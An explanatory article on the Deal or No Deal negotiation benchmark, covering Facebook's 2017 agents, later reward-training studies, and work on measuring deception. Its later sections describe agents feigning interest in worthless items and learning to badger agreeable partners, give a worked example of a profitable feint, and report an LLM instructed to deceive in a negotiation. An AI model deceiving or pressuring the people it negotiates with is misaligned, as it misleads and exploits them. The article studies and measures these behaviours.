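# How learning agents negotiate over items when each side's values are hidden: experiments from "Deal or No Deal?" (2017) to 2026

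## The game: dividing items whose worth to the other side is hidden

Deal or No Deal is a two-player negotiation game that AI researchers use to study how agents bargain when neither side knows what the other wants. Both players see the same small collection of objects, the item pool, and must agree on who takes what. Each player also has private values, the number of points each item is worth to that player, which its partner (the other player, human or machine) cannot see. If they reach a deal, each player scores the total of its private values for the items it receives. Otherwise, both score zero.

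Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) set up the game in this form at Facebook AI Research in *Deal or No Deal?*. They argued that negotiating well takes both language and planning, yet the result can be measured immediately in points. Researchers have kept using the game because of that combination. DeepMind gave a version of it to agents that had to invent their own symbols, and other groups built agents that search through possible continuations, much as chess programs do. OpenSpiel, a software library for research on games, lists it as "Bargaining" in its catalogue, *Available games*. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained large language models (the kind of program behind chatbots) on nearly the same rules.

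The experiments give evidence on whether agents trained to score points pretend to want items they do not value, whether their messages stay recognisable as human language, whether they use a channel for free talk when they have one, and what changes when their reward includes their partner's points.

### The rules

The standard pool holds between five and seven items of three types: books, hats and balls. Items of the same type are interchangeable, so three counts describe the pool and three values describe what a player wants. The values are whole numbers, zero or higher, and Lewis and colleagues drew them at random under three constraints: the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, every item is worth something to at least one player, and some items are worth something to both. The last constraint makes it impossible for both players to score 10. Because the total is fixed, a player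 who scores 6 has 60% of the value it could have received.

The players take turns writing messages. Once one of them marks the negotiation as settled, each separately enters the split it thinks they agreed on, and if the two entries conflict, both score zero. After ten turns the players may also give up, in which case both score zero. A game can therefore end without a deal because the players misunderstood each other or because they refused to agree.

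Write the pool as a list of counts p, the items that player A receives as x, and the two players' values as v_A and v_B. The payoffs are then

r_A = v_A · x

r_B = v_B · (p − x)

where the dot stands for the dot product: multiply each count by the matching value and add up the results. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put the first constraint in the same terms: v_A · p = v_B · p = 10.

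Experiments differ in how a negotiation ends, which affects how the players bargain. If both players know which turn is the last, whoever proposes on that turn can offer almost nothing, and the partner does best to accept because refusing yields zero. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem with a fixed limit of ten turns in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* and switched to a limit drawn at random. In Li and Wellman's version, talks can end at random after any round and payoffs shrink with each round, so both players lose something by delaying.

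### A pool with 24 possible splits

In one example, the pool holds one book, two hats and three balls. Player A values the book at 1, each hat at 3 and each ball at 1, while Player B values them at 4, 0 and 2. The whole pool is therefore worth 10 to each player (1 + 6 + 3 for A and 4 + 0 + 6 for B). A can get zero or one book, zero to two hats and zero to three balls, so there are 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 possible splits. The table gives both players' payoffs for each split, with A's first.

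| What A takes besides hats | A takes no hat | A takes one hat | A takes both hats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 0, 10 | 3, 10 | **6, 10** |
| 1 ball | 1, 8 | 4, 8 | **7, 8** |
| 2 balls | 2, 6 | 5, 6 | **8, 6** |
| 3 balls | 3, 4 | 6, 4 | **9, 4** |
| book | 1, 6 | 4, 6 | 7, 6 |
| book and 1 ball | 2, 4 | 5, 4 | 8, 4 |
| book and 2 balls | 3, 2 | 6, 2 | 9, 2 |
| book and 3 balls | 4, 0 | 7, 0 | **10, 0** |

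If A takes both hats and two balls, for instance, it scores 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 8. B gets the book and the remaining ball and scores 4 + 2 = 6.

The five splits in bold are Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither player can gain without the other losing. All five give A both hats, because a hat is worth 3 points to A and nothing to B. Three splits in the last column are still not Pareto-optimal, because A holds the book while B holds a ball. Each of these objects is worth one point to A, but the book is worth four to B and a ball only two. Trading the book for a ball would leave A's score unchanged and raise B's by two points.

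The joint score is the sum of the two payoffs. It falls from 16 to 15, 14, 13 and 10 down the table's bold splits. Experimenters report both joint scores and the share of deals that are Pareto-optimal, and a deal can be better on one measure and worse on the other. For example, the split that pays 10 and 0 is Pareto-optimal, with a joint score of 10. The split that pays 5 and 6 has a joint score of 11 but is not Pareto-optimal, because both players would gain by switching to the split that pays 7 and 8.

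This game is partly cooperative and partly competitive. B loses no points by giving A the hats, and any of the first four bold splits leaves both players far better off than no deal. But as you go down the column, each ball that passes from B to A gives A one point and takes two from B, so A prefers the bottom of the column and B the top.

Suppose neither player reveals its values and they take three items each. If A gets a book, a hat and a ball, A scores 5 and B scores 4. If they had shared their values, they could have given A the hats and B everything else, for scores of 6 and 10. Both players gain, and the joint score rises from 9 to 16. The highest joint score comes from giving each item to whoever values it more, which neither player can work out alone because each sees only its own values. People often don't even look for such a split. *Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual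 Humans*, by Gratch, DeVault and colleagues, describes a "fixed-pie" bias, in which inexperienced negotiators assume that whatever suits one side must hurt the other.

But revealing values truthfully can hurt a player. Before anyone speaks, A knows only that B's values for one book, two hats and three balls total 10, which leaves fourteen possible sets of whole-number values. If B truthfully says that hats are worth nothing to it, four sets remain, and in all four B loses nothing by giving A both hats. A might otherwise have given up the book and all three balls to secure the hats, which supply 6 of its 10 points, and B would have scored 10. Now A can count on getting the hats and hold out for two balls as well, leaving B with 6. Gratch and colleagues describe the same danger for a player who reveals a great deal and learns nothing in return.

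B could also do the reverse and demand the hats, then "concede" them later for the book and the balls. This is feigned interest, and the rules favour it because every item is worth something to at least one player. A player that values an item at zero therefore knows that its partner wants it.

Haggling over a single price leaves much less room for any of this. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), language models play a buying-and-selling game in which a price P pays the seller P − 40 and the buyer 90 − P. The payoffs add up to 50 at any price, so every deal is Pareto-optimal, and knowing more about the partner only helps a player take a larger share. In the item example, by contrast, the joint score runs from 4 to 16. Negotiation researchers call the price game single-issue and the item game multi-issue. *PieArena* (2026) gives another example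 of a multi-issue negotiation, a job offer with a salary, a start date and a location.

Pan and colleagues also have some evidence that this difference affects play. They let one side's model consult a simulated user, the person it was bargaining for, during the negotiation. In the price game, this raised that side's payout by about 36% on average across eight models. In Deal or No Deal, the average change was −0.7%, too small to distinguish from zero. Their explanation is that a player of the item game gains by finding good trades as well as by pushing hard. That fits the payoffs, but the comparison is confounded because in Deal or No Deal the models with a user also made less aggressive opening offers than those without.

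### Learning, talk and reward

An agent can learn the game by imitation. Researchers collect negotiations between people and train a model to predict what a person would write next, given the pool of items, the values and the conversation so far. The agent picks up people's phrasing and their willingness to compromise. Training doesn't reward points, so it doesn't push the agent to bargain better than people did.

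In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from the points it scores. It plays many negotiations, and after each one the training procedure makes the choices that preceded a good score more likely and those that preceded a poor score less likely. Nobody marks individual messages as good or bad. Honesty and good English increase the reward only if they raise the agent's score or the researchers reward them directly.

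A learning agent needs a partner to practise with, and people are slow and expensive. Researchers commonly use self-play, in which an agent trains or is tested against a copy of itself. But the copy shares the agent's habits, and the two can settle into conventions that no outsider would follow. One alternative is a fixed partner, which does not learn. A stricter check is to test the agent with a held-out partner, one it never encountered in training.

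The researchers must also decide how the players communicate. In a proposal channel, an agent shows its partner a proposed split and is bound by it if the partner accepts. A talk channel carries symbols with no preset meaning. These messages are cheap talk, which means they are free to send, don't commit the sender to anything and can't be checked by the receiver. (The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) credits the term to the economists Farrell and Rabin (1996).) Plain English can be cheap talk too. B may falsely write that it values hats highly, and the rules don't punish the lie. Game theorists have long studied when such messages can be informative if the players' interests conflict.

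Finally, somebody has to choose whose points count. An agent with a self-interested reward trains on its own points only. An agent with a prosocial reward trains on the sum of both players' points. Cao and colleagues treat the two as cases of one formula, which for agent A reads

R = α r_A + β r_B

with α = 1 and β = 0 for the self-interested agent, and α = β = 1 for the prosocial one. In the example, a self-interested A would rather have the split that pays 9 and 4 than the one that pays 6 and 10. A prosocial A ranks them the other way round, 16 against 13, and gives up three of its own points to get there. Two prosocial agents always receive the same reward, so neither has anything to gain by misleading the other into a worse split. Their private values are as hidden as before, though, and they still have to find out which of them values each item more.

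### Where the game came from

Swapping objects that people value differently is one of the founding examples of bargaining theory. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) imagined two men, Bill and Jack, who own nine objects between them, including a book, a ball and a hat. Each man adds up the values he places on his objects, and both gain zero if they fail to cooperate. Nash set out a few conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet and proved that only one solution meets them all, the one with the largest product of the two men's gains. In the table above, his rule selects the split worth 6 and 10, with a product of 60, over the split worth 7 and 8, with a product of 56. But Nash assumed that each man fully knows the other's tastes. A and B each know only their own values, so neither can calculate the product.

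Economists later studied bargaining over several issues. Chaim Fershtman's *The importance of the agenda in bargaining* (1990) analysed players who settle issues one at a time in an agreed order. He showed that the order can affect the result, and that players who disagree about which issues matter most may end with an inefficient deal. Lewis and colleagues cite his paper for the general type of problem, but they took their particular task from elsewhere.

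They based the task on a role-play in *Toward Natural Turn-Taking in a Virtual Human Negotiation Agent* (DeVault, Mell and Gratch, 2015), which traces multi-issue bargaining tasks back to work by Kelley and Schenitzki in 1972. Two people divide the contents of a storage locker: one painting, two lamps and three records, a pool of the same shape as the one in the example. Each has a private table of payoffs. DeVault and colleagues wanted to study the timing of speech, including pauses and interruptions, in a conversation where people have to think hard. They had 89 pairs negotiate face to face, and another 30 people negotiate with an animated character while two hidden operators selected its words and gestures. Participants' earnings became tickets in a lottery for $100. Those who failed to agree within fifteen minutes received as many tickets as one of their highest-valued items would have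 brought.

Side A in this role-play always liked records best. Side B had either the same order of preference or a complementary one that put lamps first, and in both cases the painting was worth nothing to B. DeVault and colleagues note that people in such tasks often withhold or misstate their interests to protect themselves or gain an advantage, and so miss deals that would have suited both sides. Feigning interest was already a familiar human tactic in this task before any learning agent played it. Gratch and colleagues explain that B could claim to want the painting, then give up that claim in return for something it values.

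Lewis and colleagues kept the game's structure but replaced speech with typed messages and set the values by random draw. They also dropped the consolation tickets, so players scored zero if they made no deal. Any split that gives a player even one point is therefore better than no deal, at least if the player cares only about points. The machine player changed most. The operators behind the animated character had chosen from 11,487 prepared utterances, while Facebook's 2017 agents had to produce their own sentences and learn which ones earned points.

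## Facebook's 2017 agents: imitation, reward training and planning ahead

Lewis and colleagues presented Facebook's agents in September 2017 at a conference on language processing in Copenhagen. Each agent was built on a neural network that first learned to imitate people playing the game. Some versions then practised against a copy of that network and learned from their scores, and some simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing each message. The version that did both beat the imitation network by 8.3 points to 4.2. With people it scored 4.6, slightly less than the imitation network did, because so many of its negotiations ended in no deal.

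### 5,808 negotiations between people

The training data came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Lewis and colleagues accepted only workers in the United States with at least 5,000 earlier tasks and a 95% approval rate. They paid $0.15 per negotiation, plus $0.05 for a maximum score. The workers produced 5,808 dialogues from 2,236 scenarios. Each scenario consisted of a pool of items and both players' private values for them. The researchers kept 252 of the scenarios out of training and used them to test the agents.

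Conversations averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each. Players reached a deal in 80.1% of them and scored 6.0 points on average, and 76.9% of the deals were Pareto-optimal. Some conversations were heated, such as one in Lewis's slides about the project, *Deal of No Deal?*, where two people threaten each other with no deal until one settles for a hat and a book.

### A network that predicts both players' words

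The imitation agent is a recurrent neural network that reads a conversation one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it as a list of numbers. It starts from six numbers, the count and value of each of the three item types. A small component condenses these into a summary of the agent's goals. At each step, the main component uses the running summary, the latest word and the goal summary to assign a probability to each possible next word.

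After the conversation ends, another component processes it forwards and backwards, weights some words more than others, and predicts how many items of each type go to each player. The agent then submits the most probable split that gives every item to exactly one player.

Training adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

L = − Σ log p(x_t | x_0 … x_(t−1), g) − 0.5 Σ log p(o_j | x, g)

Here g stands for the six starting numbers, x_t for the word at position t, x for the whole conversation and o_j for one part of the final split. The first sum is large when the network gives a low probability to the words people wrote, and the second is large when it gives a low probability to the splits they agreed on.

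Each human dialogue supplied two training examples, one from each player's side, with markers showing who wrote what. The network learned to predict its partner's words as well as its own. It only has to produce its own words in a real negotiation, but because it can also predict replies, it can act as a simulated partner. Facebook's other two techniques, reward training and planning ahead, both depend on having one.

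The agent adjusts its word probabilities to favour likelier words, squaring the odds between any two, and then picks each word at random according to the adjusted probabilities. Its English is fluent, but it gives in too easily. In Lewis's slides, it accepts when its partner claims every item. One cause, according to Lewis and colleagues, is that there are many ways to phrase a counter-offer and only a few ways to agree, so a particular acceptance such as "deal" is often more probable than any particular counter-offer. L also does not depend on how many points the agent scores.

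### Training on points

For reward training, Lewis and colleagues used two copies of the imitation agent. Only copy A kept learning, because the messages drifted away from English when both copies learned. Copy A played 4,086 simulated negotiations and was rewarded only for its own outcome.

After each game, the training procedure gives every word that A wrote a credit:

R(x_t) = γ^(T−t) (r_A − μ)

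In this formula r_A is A's score, μ is the running average of its earlier scores, T is the length of the dialogue and γ is 0.95. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, then moves the network's parameters in the direction

Σ R(x_t) ∇ log p(x_t | x_0 … x_(t−1), g)

where the sum runs over A's words and ∇ marks the direction in parameter space that makes a word more probable, so a negative credit makes it less probable.

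Suppose A has been averaging 6 points. If it scores 9, the last word of the dialogue gets a credit of 3. If there is no deal, A scores 0 and the last word gets −6. The credit is multiplied by 0.95 for each word further back, so a word twenty places earlier gets about 36% as much. This method is crude because words that made no difference in a good game gain credit along with those that helped, and it takes many games to separate them. After every four of these updates, the researchers made one imitation update on human dialogues to keep A's messages close to English.

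No deal is therefore the worst outcome for A in training, but A can only learn to avoid whatever makes B refuse. B seldom refused, having learned from conversations of which four in five ended in agreement, so A had little pressure to compromise.

### Planning with simulated conversations

The third technique, dialogue rollouts, works during play and needs no further training. Before each turn, the agent generates 10 candidate messages. For each candidate, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times (50 simulations in all), writing both sides' messages and working out the final split. It then sends the candidate with the highest average score.

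For a candidate message u, the estimate is

R(u) = average of r(o) · p(o | x)

where r(o) is the agent's score from the predicted split o. The factor p(o | x) is the probability that the network gives that split after the simulated conversation x. It lowers the estimate for conversations with an unclear outcome, after which the players might enter different splits.

Lewis illustrates this with a partner who offers the agent one book and keeps everything else. The agent can accept, which is worth 2 points, or refuse and demand all three hats. In one simulated continuation the partner gives in and the agent scores 9, and in another the partner offers two hats and the agent scores 6. The average is 7.5, so the agent refuses.

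Refusing once looks worthwhile even if real people sometimes walk away. With these numbers, accepting 2 points becomes the better choice only if the partner would walk away more than 73% of the time. But the agent repeats the calculation at every turn, using simulated replies from the same agreeable network. If the simulated partner still seems likely to give in, the agent refuses again, even when a real person would have lost patience.

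### Results against the imitation agent and against people

Facebook tested four agents: the imitation agent, the same agent after reward training, the imitation agent with rollouts, and the imitation agent with both. Each negotiated with the imitation agent and with people recruited on Mechanical Turk. In the table, each pair of scores lists the tested agent's first and its partner's second. Games without a deal count as zero except in the fifth column.

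| Agent | Score against imitation agent | Deals with imitation agent | Score with people | Score with people, deals only | Deals with people | Joint score per game with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 5.4, 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7, 5.8 | 6.2, 7.6 | 76.5% | 10.5 |
| Reward training | 7.1, 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3, 5.0 | 6.4, 7.5 | 67.3% | 9.3 |
| Rollouts | 7.3, 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2, 5.4 | 7.1, 7.4 | 72.1% | 10.6 |
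| Reward training and rollouts | 8.3, 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6, 4.2 | 8.0, 7.1 | 57.2% | 8.8 |

The harder bargainers reached deals with the imitation agent more often than two imitation agents did with each other. The combined agent did so in 94.4% of games, while taking almost twice as many points as its partner. With people, however, it reached a deal in only 57.2% of games, compared with 76.5% for the imitation agent.

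With people, the agent reached a deal in 57.2% of games and scored 8.0 points per deal, so it averaged about 4.6 points per game. To match the imitation agent's average of 4.7, it needed a deal in about 59% of games. If it had closed deals as often as the imitation agent, still at 8.0 points each, it would have averaged 6.1. That estimate is probably too high, because the 8.0 comes only from games in which the partner stayed, and those may have been the games where the agent's demands happened to suit the partner best.

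The combined agent made better deals with people than the imitation agent did. Of its agreed splits, 82.4% were Pareto-optimal, compared with 66.2% for the imitation agent, and the joint score for agreed splits rose from 13.8 to 15.1. But the combined agent reached fewer deals, so the joint score across all games fell from 10.5 to 8.8. Most of that loss fell on the people, whose average score dropped from 5.8 to 4.2.

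Reward training seems to account for most of the drop in the deal rate with people. Adding it to the imitation agent lowered the rate by 9 percentage points, and adding it to the agent with rollouts lowered it by 15. The agent's average score fell both times too. Rollouts alone lowered the deal rate by only 4 points, and that agent had the highest average score, 5.2. Lewis and colleagues wrote that agents trained by reinforcement learning outperformed imitation agents in negotiations with people. This is true of the deals they closed (6.4 against 6.2 without rollouts), and the reward-trained agent also trailed its human partners by less, but over all games it averaged 4.3 and the imitation agent 4.7.

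Small gaps like these may be noise. Lewis and colleagues report neither the number of games with people nor any margin of error. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) retrained the reward-trained agent and tested it on about 100 people, and its average score had a standard error of 0.39 points. If Facebook's samples were of similar size, the difference between average scores of 4.6 and 4.7 would be too small to distinguish from chance, but a drop in the deal rate from 76.5% to 57.2% would be hard to explain by chance.

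Lewis and colleagues sounded more favourable in Facebook's public announcement in June 2017, where they said that the best agent "matched" human negotiators and got better deals about as often as worse ones. The agent's 4.6 points against its partners' 4.2 fit that description. But both figures are well below the 6.0 that people averaged with each other, and the announcement left out the 57.2% deal rate.

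### Why people walked away

People gave up on a partner that kept making the same demand. Facebook's combined agent had longer conversations with people than the imitation agent did, 7.2 turns against 5.3, and it often just rephrased its previous demand. Lewis and colleagues concluded that people often preferred zero points to giving in, and that the simulated partner failed to capture this. (Some of the games without a deal may have been misunderstandings.)

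"Deal or No Deal?" gives an example of stubborn play that ended well. The pool held one book, one hat and three balls. The book was worth 6 points to the agent, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. The person valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The agent asked for the book and the hat and offered the balls. The person refused and asked for just the book, leaving the rest to the agent. The agent replied "Ok" but then repeated its first demand in different words. The person checked that the offer included all three balls and accepted it, so the agent scored 10 and the person 6.

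In this case the agent's persistence helped both players. The person's proposal would have given the person 3 points and the agent 4, while the split the agent insisted on had the highest possible joint score, 16. The agent couldn't have known this when it repeated its demand, which happened to leave the person with something good.

The same behaviour fails when the demand leaves the partner with little. Lewis's slides include a conversation in which the agent sends the same sentence four times, saying it will take the balls and the hat. The person asks for the book and at least two balls, then asks whether the agent is reading the messages, and finally declares no deal.

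A simulated partner can accept a deal even when it gains nothing. Chawla and colleagues give an example with two books, one hat and three balls, in which the imitation agent valued the hat at 7, each ball at 1 and the books at zero. The reward-trained agent asked for the balls, the hat and a book. The imitation agent offered it the balls and one book, keeping the hat. The reward-trained agent then said it would take the balls and the hat, and the imitation agent answered "deal". That left the imitation agent with two books and a score of zero, the same as with no deal, while its partner scored 8. An agent trained on conversations like this one learns that insisting works, even though a person in the imitation agent's position would have nothing to lose by refusing.

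Lewis and colleagues found that the combined agent also annoyed people by opening messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, messages that start this way usually come at the end, and the partner rarely keeps bargaining, so a network trained on those dialogues predicts that the partner will accept whatever follows the word "deal". On one of Lewis's slides, a person offers a book and asks for the rest. The agent answers "OK" but restates the offer with the roles swapped, and the person replies "NO" repeatedly in capitals.

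The agent could also make concessions. In one game it first asked for all the books and hats, then let the person have all three books in return for the hats and the ball. The agent scored 7 and the person 6, again the highest joint score available. Sometimes it conceded an item that had been worthless to it from the start.

### Bad English or bad bargaining?

People may have left because the agent sounded like a broken machine, in which case better English would solve the problem. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) reran Facebook's code without rollouts or the imitation updates that had kept the messages close to English, and tested the result on Mechanical Turk. The reward-trained agent reached a deal in 33% of its games and scored 2.9. It tended to pick an offer and repeat one sentence, and people rated it 1.7 out of 5 for human-likeness.

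He and colleagues also built an agent that learned only which kind of move to make and which split to propose, while a separate component found a suitable sentence in the human dialogues. After reward training, this agent was rated 2.8 for human-likeness, but it still reached a deal in only 38% of games. More natural sentences helped little as long as the agent had learned to insist on its offer. The researchers give the same explanation as Facebook, that the simulated partner often gives in after a few rounds of insistence, while people get annoyed.

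Facebook's researchers tried a similar separation in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017). They trained one part of the network to choose what a message should achieve and another to put it into words, and applied the reward only to the first part. In games between agents, an agent repeated a message word for word in 12% of dialogues with the old training method and 1% with the new one. The new agents also scored higher with people. They averaged 6.26 points with reward training, compared with 6.01 for the old design, and 7.45 with rollouts but no reward training, compared with 6.99. People paired with people averaged 6.64. But Yarats and Lewis published no deal rates, so it's unclear whether fewer people walked away.

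### A training partner that refuses

Chawla and colleagues tested whether the agreeable training partner was to blame by replacing it with a tougher one. They first trained an uncompromising agent in Facebook's way, against the imitation agent. They then used it as the fixed partner for a new learner and counted any conversation that reached 20 messages as no deal. The new agent's reward was still self-interested, but it now scored zero whenever neither side compromised.

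The agent trained with Facebook's method failed to reach a deal with 19.8% of the people it met, compared with 9.7% for the agent trained against the uncompromising partner. The average joint score per game was 10.3 with the first agent and 12.1 with the second. Most of the gain went to the people, whose average rose from 4.70 to 6.18, while the agent's rose from 5.58 to 5.90. Chawla and colleagues found no significant difference in the agents' own points across the versions they tested.

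They also tried a "fair" reward, equal to the agent's own points minus 0.75 times the gap between the two players' scores, so the agent loses reward whenever either side does much better than the other. Agents with this reward failed to reach a deal in only 5% to 6% of games, whichever partner they had trained with. A self-interested agent trained against a fair agent failed to reach a deal in 24.4% of games, the highest rate in the study. This fits the explanation that soft training partners produce agents that people refuse to deal with.

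Another way to get a tougher partner is to keep training it. Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) argue in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* that a fixed imitation partner can't punish badgering because it has hardly seen any. As the learner tries new tactics, its messages become less like the human data, and the partner can't respond sensibly. Their method picks the conversations least familiar to the partner, has an expert continue them, and retrains the partner on the result. In their experiments, another trained model stood in for a human expert.

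Kwon and colleagues tested the agents on 101 people, each of whom negotiated with every agent. The agents exchanged structured moves such as "propose" and "insist" to avoid problems with language. Plain reward training again produced an aggressive agent with a low deal rate. The agent with the retrained partner reached more Pareto-optimal deals than the aggressive agent, and did better relative to its partners than an agent whose reward training alternated with imitation. Even the expert, trained on Facebook's full set of human dialogues, scored lower than the people it played. Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that people bargain harder than those in the dialogues did, and they suspect that crowdsourced workers often settle quickly to save time.

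All these experiments found an effect in the same direction, but its size varied widely. Reward-trained agents without rollouts failed to reach a deal in 33% of games with people in Facebook's test, 67% in He and colleagues' and 20% in Chawla and colleagues'. The experiments differed in how they trained the agents and paid the participants. Chawla and colleagues, for instance, offered a lottery bonus that depended on performance and effort. Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that larger language models have the same problem, and learn to exploit a fixed partner's habits when trained against that partner.

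### Single games with an undisclosed machine

In Facebook's experiment, each negotiation was a single game between strangers who had no reason to expect another. Walking away couldn't change how the agent behaved in later games, because it had stopped learning before it was tested with people. The 2017 data don't show what would happen in repeated games. People might refuse a stubborn partner sooner to make it concede more next time, or they might learn that it never concedes and accept what it leaves them.

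Facebook's pay scale for collecting the dialogues also gave workers little reason to accept a bad deal. A worker who refused one gave up at most a chance at five cents, and could save time by ending a tiresome conversation. People with more money at stake might be less willing to walk away.

Facebook's researchers also told the people in their tests that they were dealing with another person, and few seemed to realize they weren't. This probably affected the deal rate. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability and anger* reports that people often refuse offers below 40% of the total, but refuse significantly less often when they think a computer made the offer. By analogy, some of the people who walked away from Facebook's agent might have accepted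 a deal if they had known it was a computer program.

More recent evidence on bargaining with a known machine is mixed. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players faced one partner labelled as AI and one labelled as human. They kept an average of 5.37 points in deals with the AI-labelled partner and 5.26 in deals with the human-labelled one. The adjusted difference was 0.18 points, with a 95% confidence interval that just included zero. These figures cover only completed deals, whereas Facebook's agent lost its points in games that ended without one.

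## Feigned interest in worthless items, and how deception has been measured since

Lewis and colleagues wrote that Facebook's 2017 agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. As evidence, they reported "numerous cases" of agents feigning interest in a worthless item and conceding it later. They printed one example but did not say how often this happened. They considered deception a complex skill, because it requires forming an idea of what the partner believes, and children learn it relatively late.

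### The dialogue about the books

The pool held four books, two hats and one ball. The agent, which used both reward training and rollouts, valued each hat at 5 points and everything else at zero. The person valued each book at 1, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2.

The agent opened by offering the person the ball in exchange for the hats and four books, though the books were worth nothing to it. The deal would have given the agent 10 points and the person 2. The person refused, saying the ball was "not going to give me anything". This was untrue, since the ball was worth as much to the person as a hat, but the person may only have meant that it wasn't enough. The agent then said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. The person agreed, and the agent scored 10 points and the person 6.

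Giving up the books cost the agent nothing, as both of its offers were worth 10 points to it.

But a single conversation can't show whether asking for the books gained the agent anything. Only three splits of this pool are Pareto-optimal. The agent and the person score 10 and 6 if the agent takes both hats, 5 and 8 if they take one each, and 0 and 10 if the person takes both. The first split has the highest joint score (16) and the highest product of scores (60), so two players who knew each other's values could well have settled on it. If the agent had opened with its second offer, it might have reached the same deal sooner. But the person might then have asked for one of the hats, which would have made the scores slightly more equal. The demand for the books may have prevented this.

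Researchers could test whether feigning interest earns an agent more points by replaying the same scenarios with an agent that never asks for items it values at zero. "Deal or No Deal?" doesn't report this comparison, or how often the imitation agent or people asked for worthless items. If the imitation agent asked for them as often as the agents trained to earn points, those agents didn't learn the tactic by pursuing points.

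### Deception, or just a large opening demand?

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reviews philosophers' definitions of deception. The dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", also covers people who mislead by accident, so some philosophers require that the deceiver intend the false belief. Others don't, and some count omissions that leave a person mistaken. By a strict standard, the 2017 agent deceived its partner only if the partner came to believe something false, the agent gained from that belief, and something in the agent functioned as intent.

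The dialogue contains little evidence that the person falsely believed the agent wanted the books. The agent made an offer but never stated what the books were worth to it. People who haggle expect a first offer to ask for too much, and this person objected only that the ball was too little.

Whether the agent intended to deceive is harder to judge. It planned ahead, so in a loose sense it asked for the books because that tended to end well in its simulated conversations. The simulated partner's replies may have depended on what the demand implied about the agent's values, or the partner may have simply given in to large demands, as the imitation agent often did. Only the first resembles deception, since the second is closer to pressure, which can change what a partner does without changing what it believes.

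Alternatively, the agent may have opened by asking for nearly everything and, when the person objected, given up the items that were worth nothing to it. Its opening may even have been a stock phrase, since 76% of the imitation agent's messages in self-play appeared word for word in the human dialogues. Lewis and colleagues do suggest how planning could favour deceptive messages. People were generally honest in the training data, so an agent that only imitates them would seldom send a deceptive message, but an agent that picks messages by expected score might still send one.

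The agent did not always ask for items it valued at zero. In the stubborn dialogue described earlier, the same type of agent valued three balls at zero and offered them in its first message. An agent that habitually feigned interest would have asked for them. But that dialogue also counts against the rival reading, because the agent asked for only two of the five objects. With only one example on each side, the missing figure for how often agents feigned interest matters a good deal.

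### When a feint does pay

The pool of one book, two hats and three balls shows how feigned interest can raise a player's score. Player A values the book at 1 point, each hat at 3 and each ball at 1, while player B values them at 4, 0 and 2. Suppose A believes what B tells it and aims for the most equal Pareto-optimal split, but will accept an offer that looks better for itself.

If B is honest, the most equal of these splits pays A 7 and B 8. Now suppose B claims to have the same values as A. A can't rule this out, because those values also total 10 for the whole pool. If the claim were true, for every point one player gained, the other would lose one, and the most equal split would give each player a hat, two of the other four objects and 5 points. B then pretends to concede by offering A both hats in exchange for the book and all the balls. A would score 6 instead of 5 and believes that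 B would score only 4, so A accepts.

| | Honest B | B feigns interest in the hats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values B claims for a book, hat and ball | 4, 0, 2 | 1, 3, 1 |
| A receives | both hats, one ball | both hats |
| B receives | book, two balls | book, three balls |
| Scores as A sees them (A, B) | 7, 8 | 6, 4 |
| Actual scores (A, B) | 7, 8 | 6, 10 |

B gains two points from the lie and A loses one. But the tactic is risky, because B knows from the rules that A wants the hats but doesn't know how much. If each hat were worth only 1 point to A, A could take the book and balls, worth 8 points to A, and leave B with both hats and a score of zero.

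The lie also raises the joint score from 15 to 16, and both deals are Pareto-optimal. An experimenter who looked only at these results would rate the dishonest game higher. Detecting the lie requires a record of what B said or an estimate of what A believed.

### Measuring what the listener believes

Abdulhai and colleagues' measure is based on the listener's beliefs. They have two language models talk to each other, one of which may try to mislead. The other, the listener, gets no warning. They then use a language model to estimate the listener's beliefs before the conversation and after it, and compare both with the truth. Their score, belief misalignment, is

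M = (1/n) (Σ |φ_i − b_i(n)| − Σ |φ_i − b_i(0)|)

Here φ_i is the truth about fact i, b_i(0) is the listener's initial belief about it, and b_i(n) is the listener's belief after the last of the speaker's n messages. M is positive if the listener ends up further from the truth than it began. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer starts out wrong about two features of a house and is right about every feature after three honest messages from the seller, so M = (0 − 2)/3, about −0.67.

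This kind of measure can distinguish the two games in the table above. A's errors about B's three values add up to 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 points if A believes the feint, and to zero if B is honest.

The measure can also detect deception that involves few false statements. Abdulhai and colleagues give an example in which two countries negotiate over a shared river, and the model representing one of them is instructed to deceive. Its country cares most about water for irrigation, but the model says that its farmers have moved to drought-resistant crops and that hydropower is now the priority. It makes concessions on other issues and keeps its full irrigation volumes. The model is feigning interest in hydropower, which has little value to its country but is not worthless. Belief misalignment for this conversation is 0.72, while a count of false statements gives 0.2.

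Belief misalignment depends on the listener as well as the speaker. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that a listener who misreads an honest speaker raises the score, while a sceptical listener who ignores a lie keeps it low. The measure also leaves out intent. They checked it against the judgments of 20 people, who rated 60 conversations, 15 from each of four tasks. Its correlation with these ratings was 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures.

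### Results for Deal or No Deal

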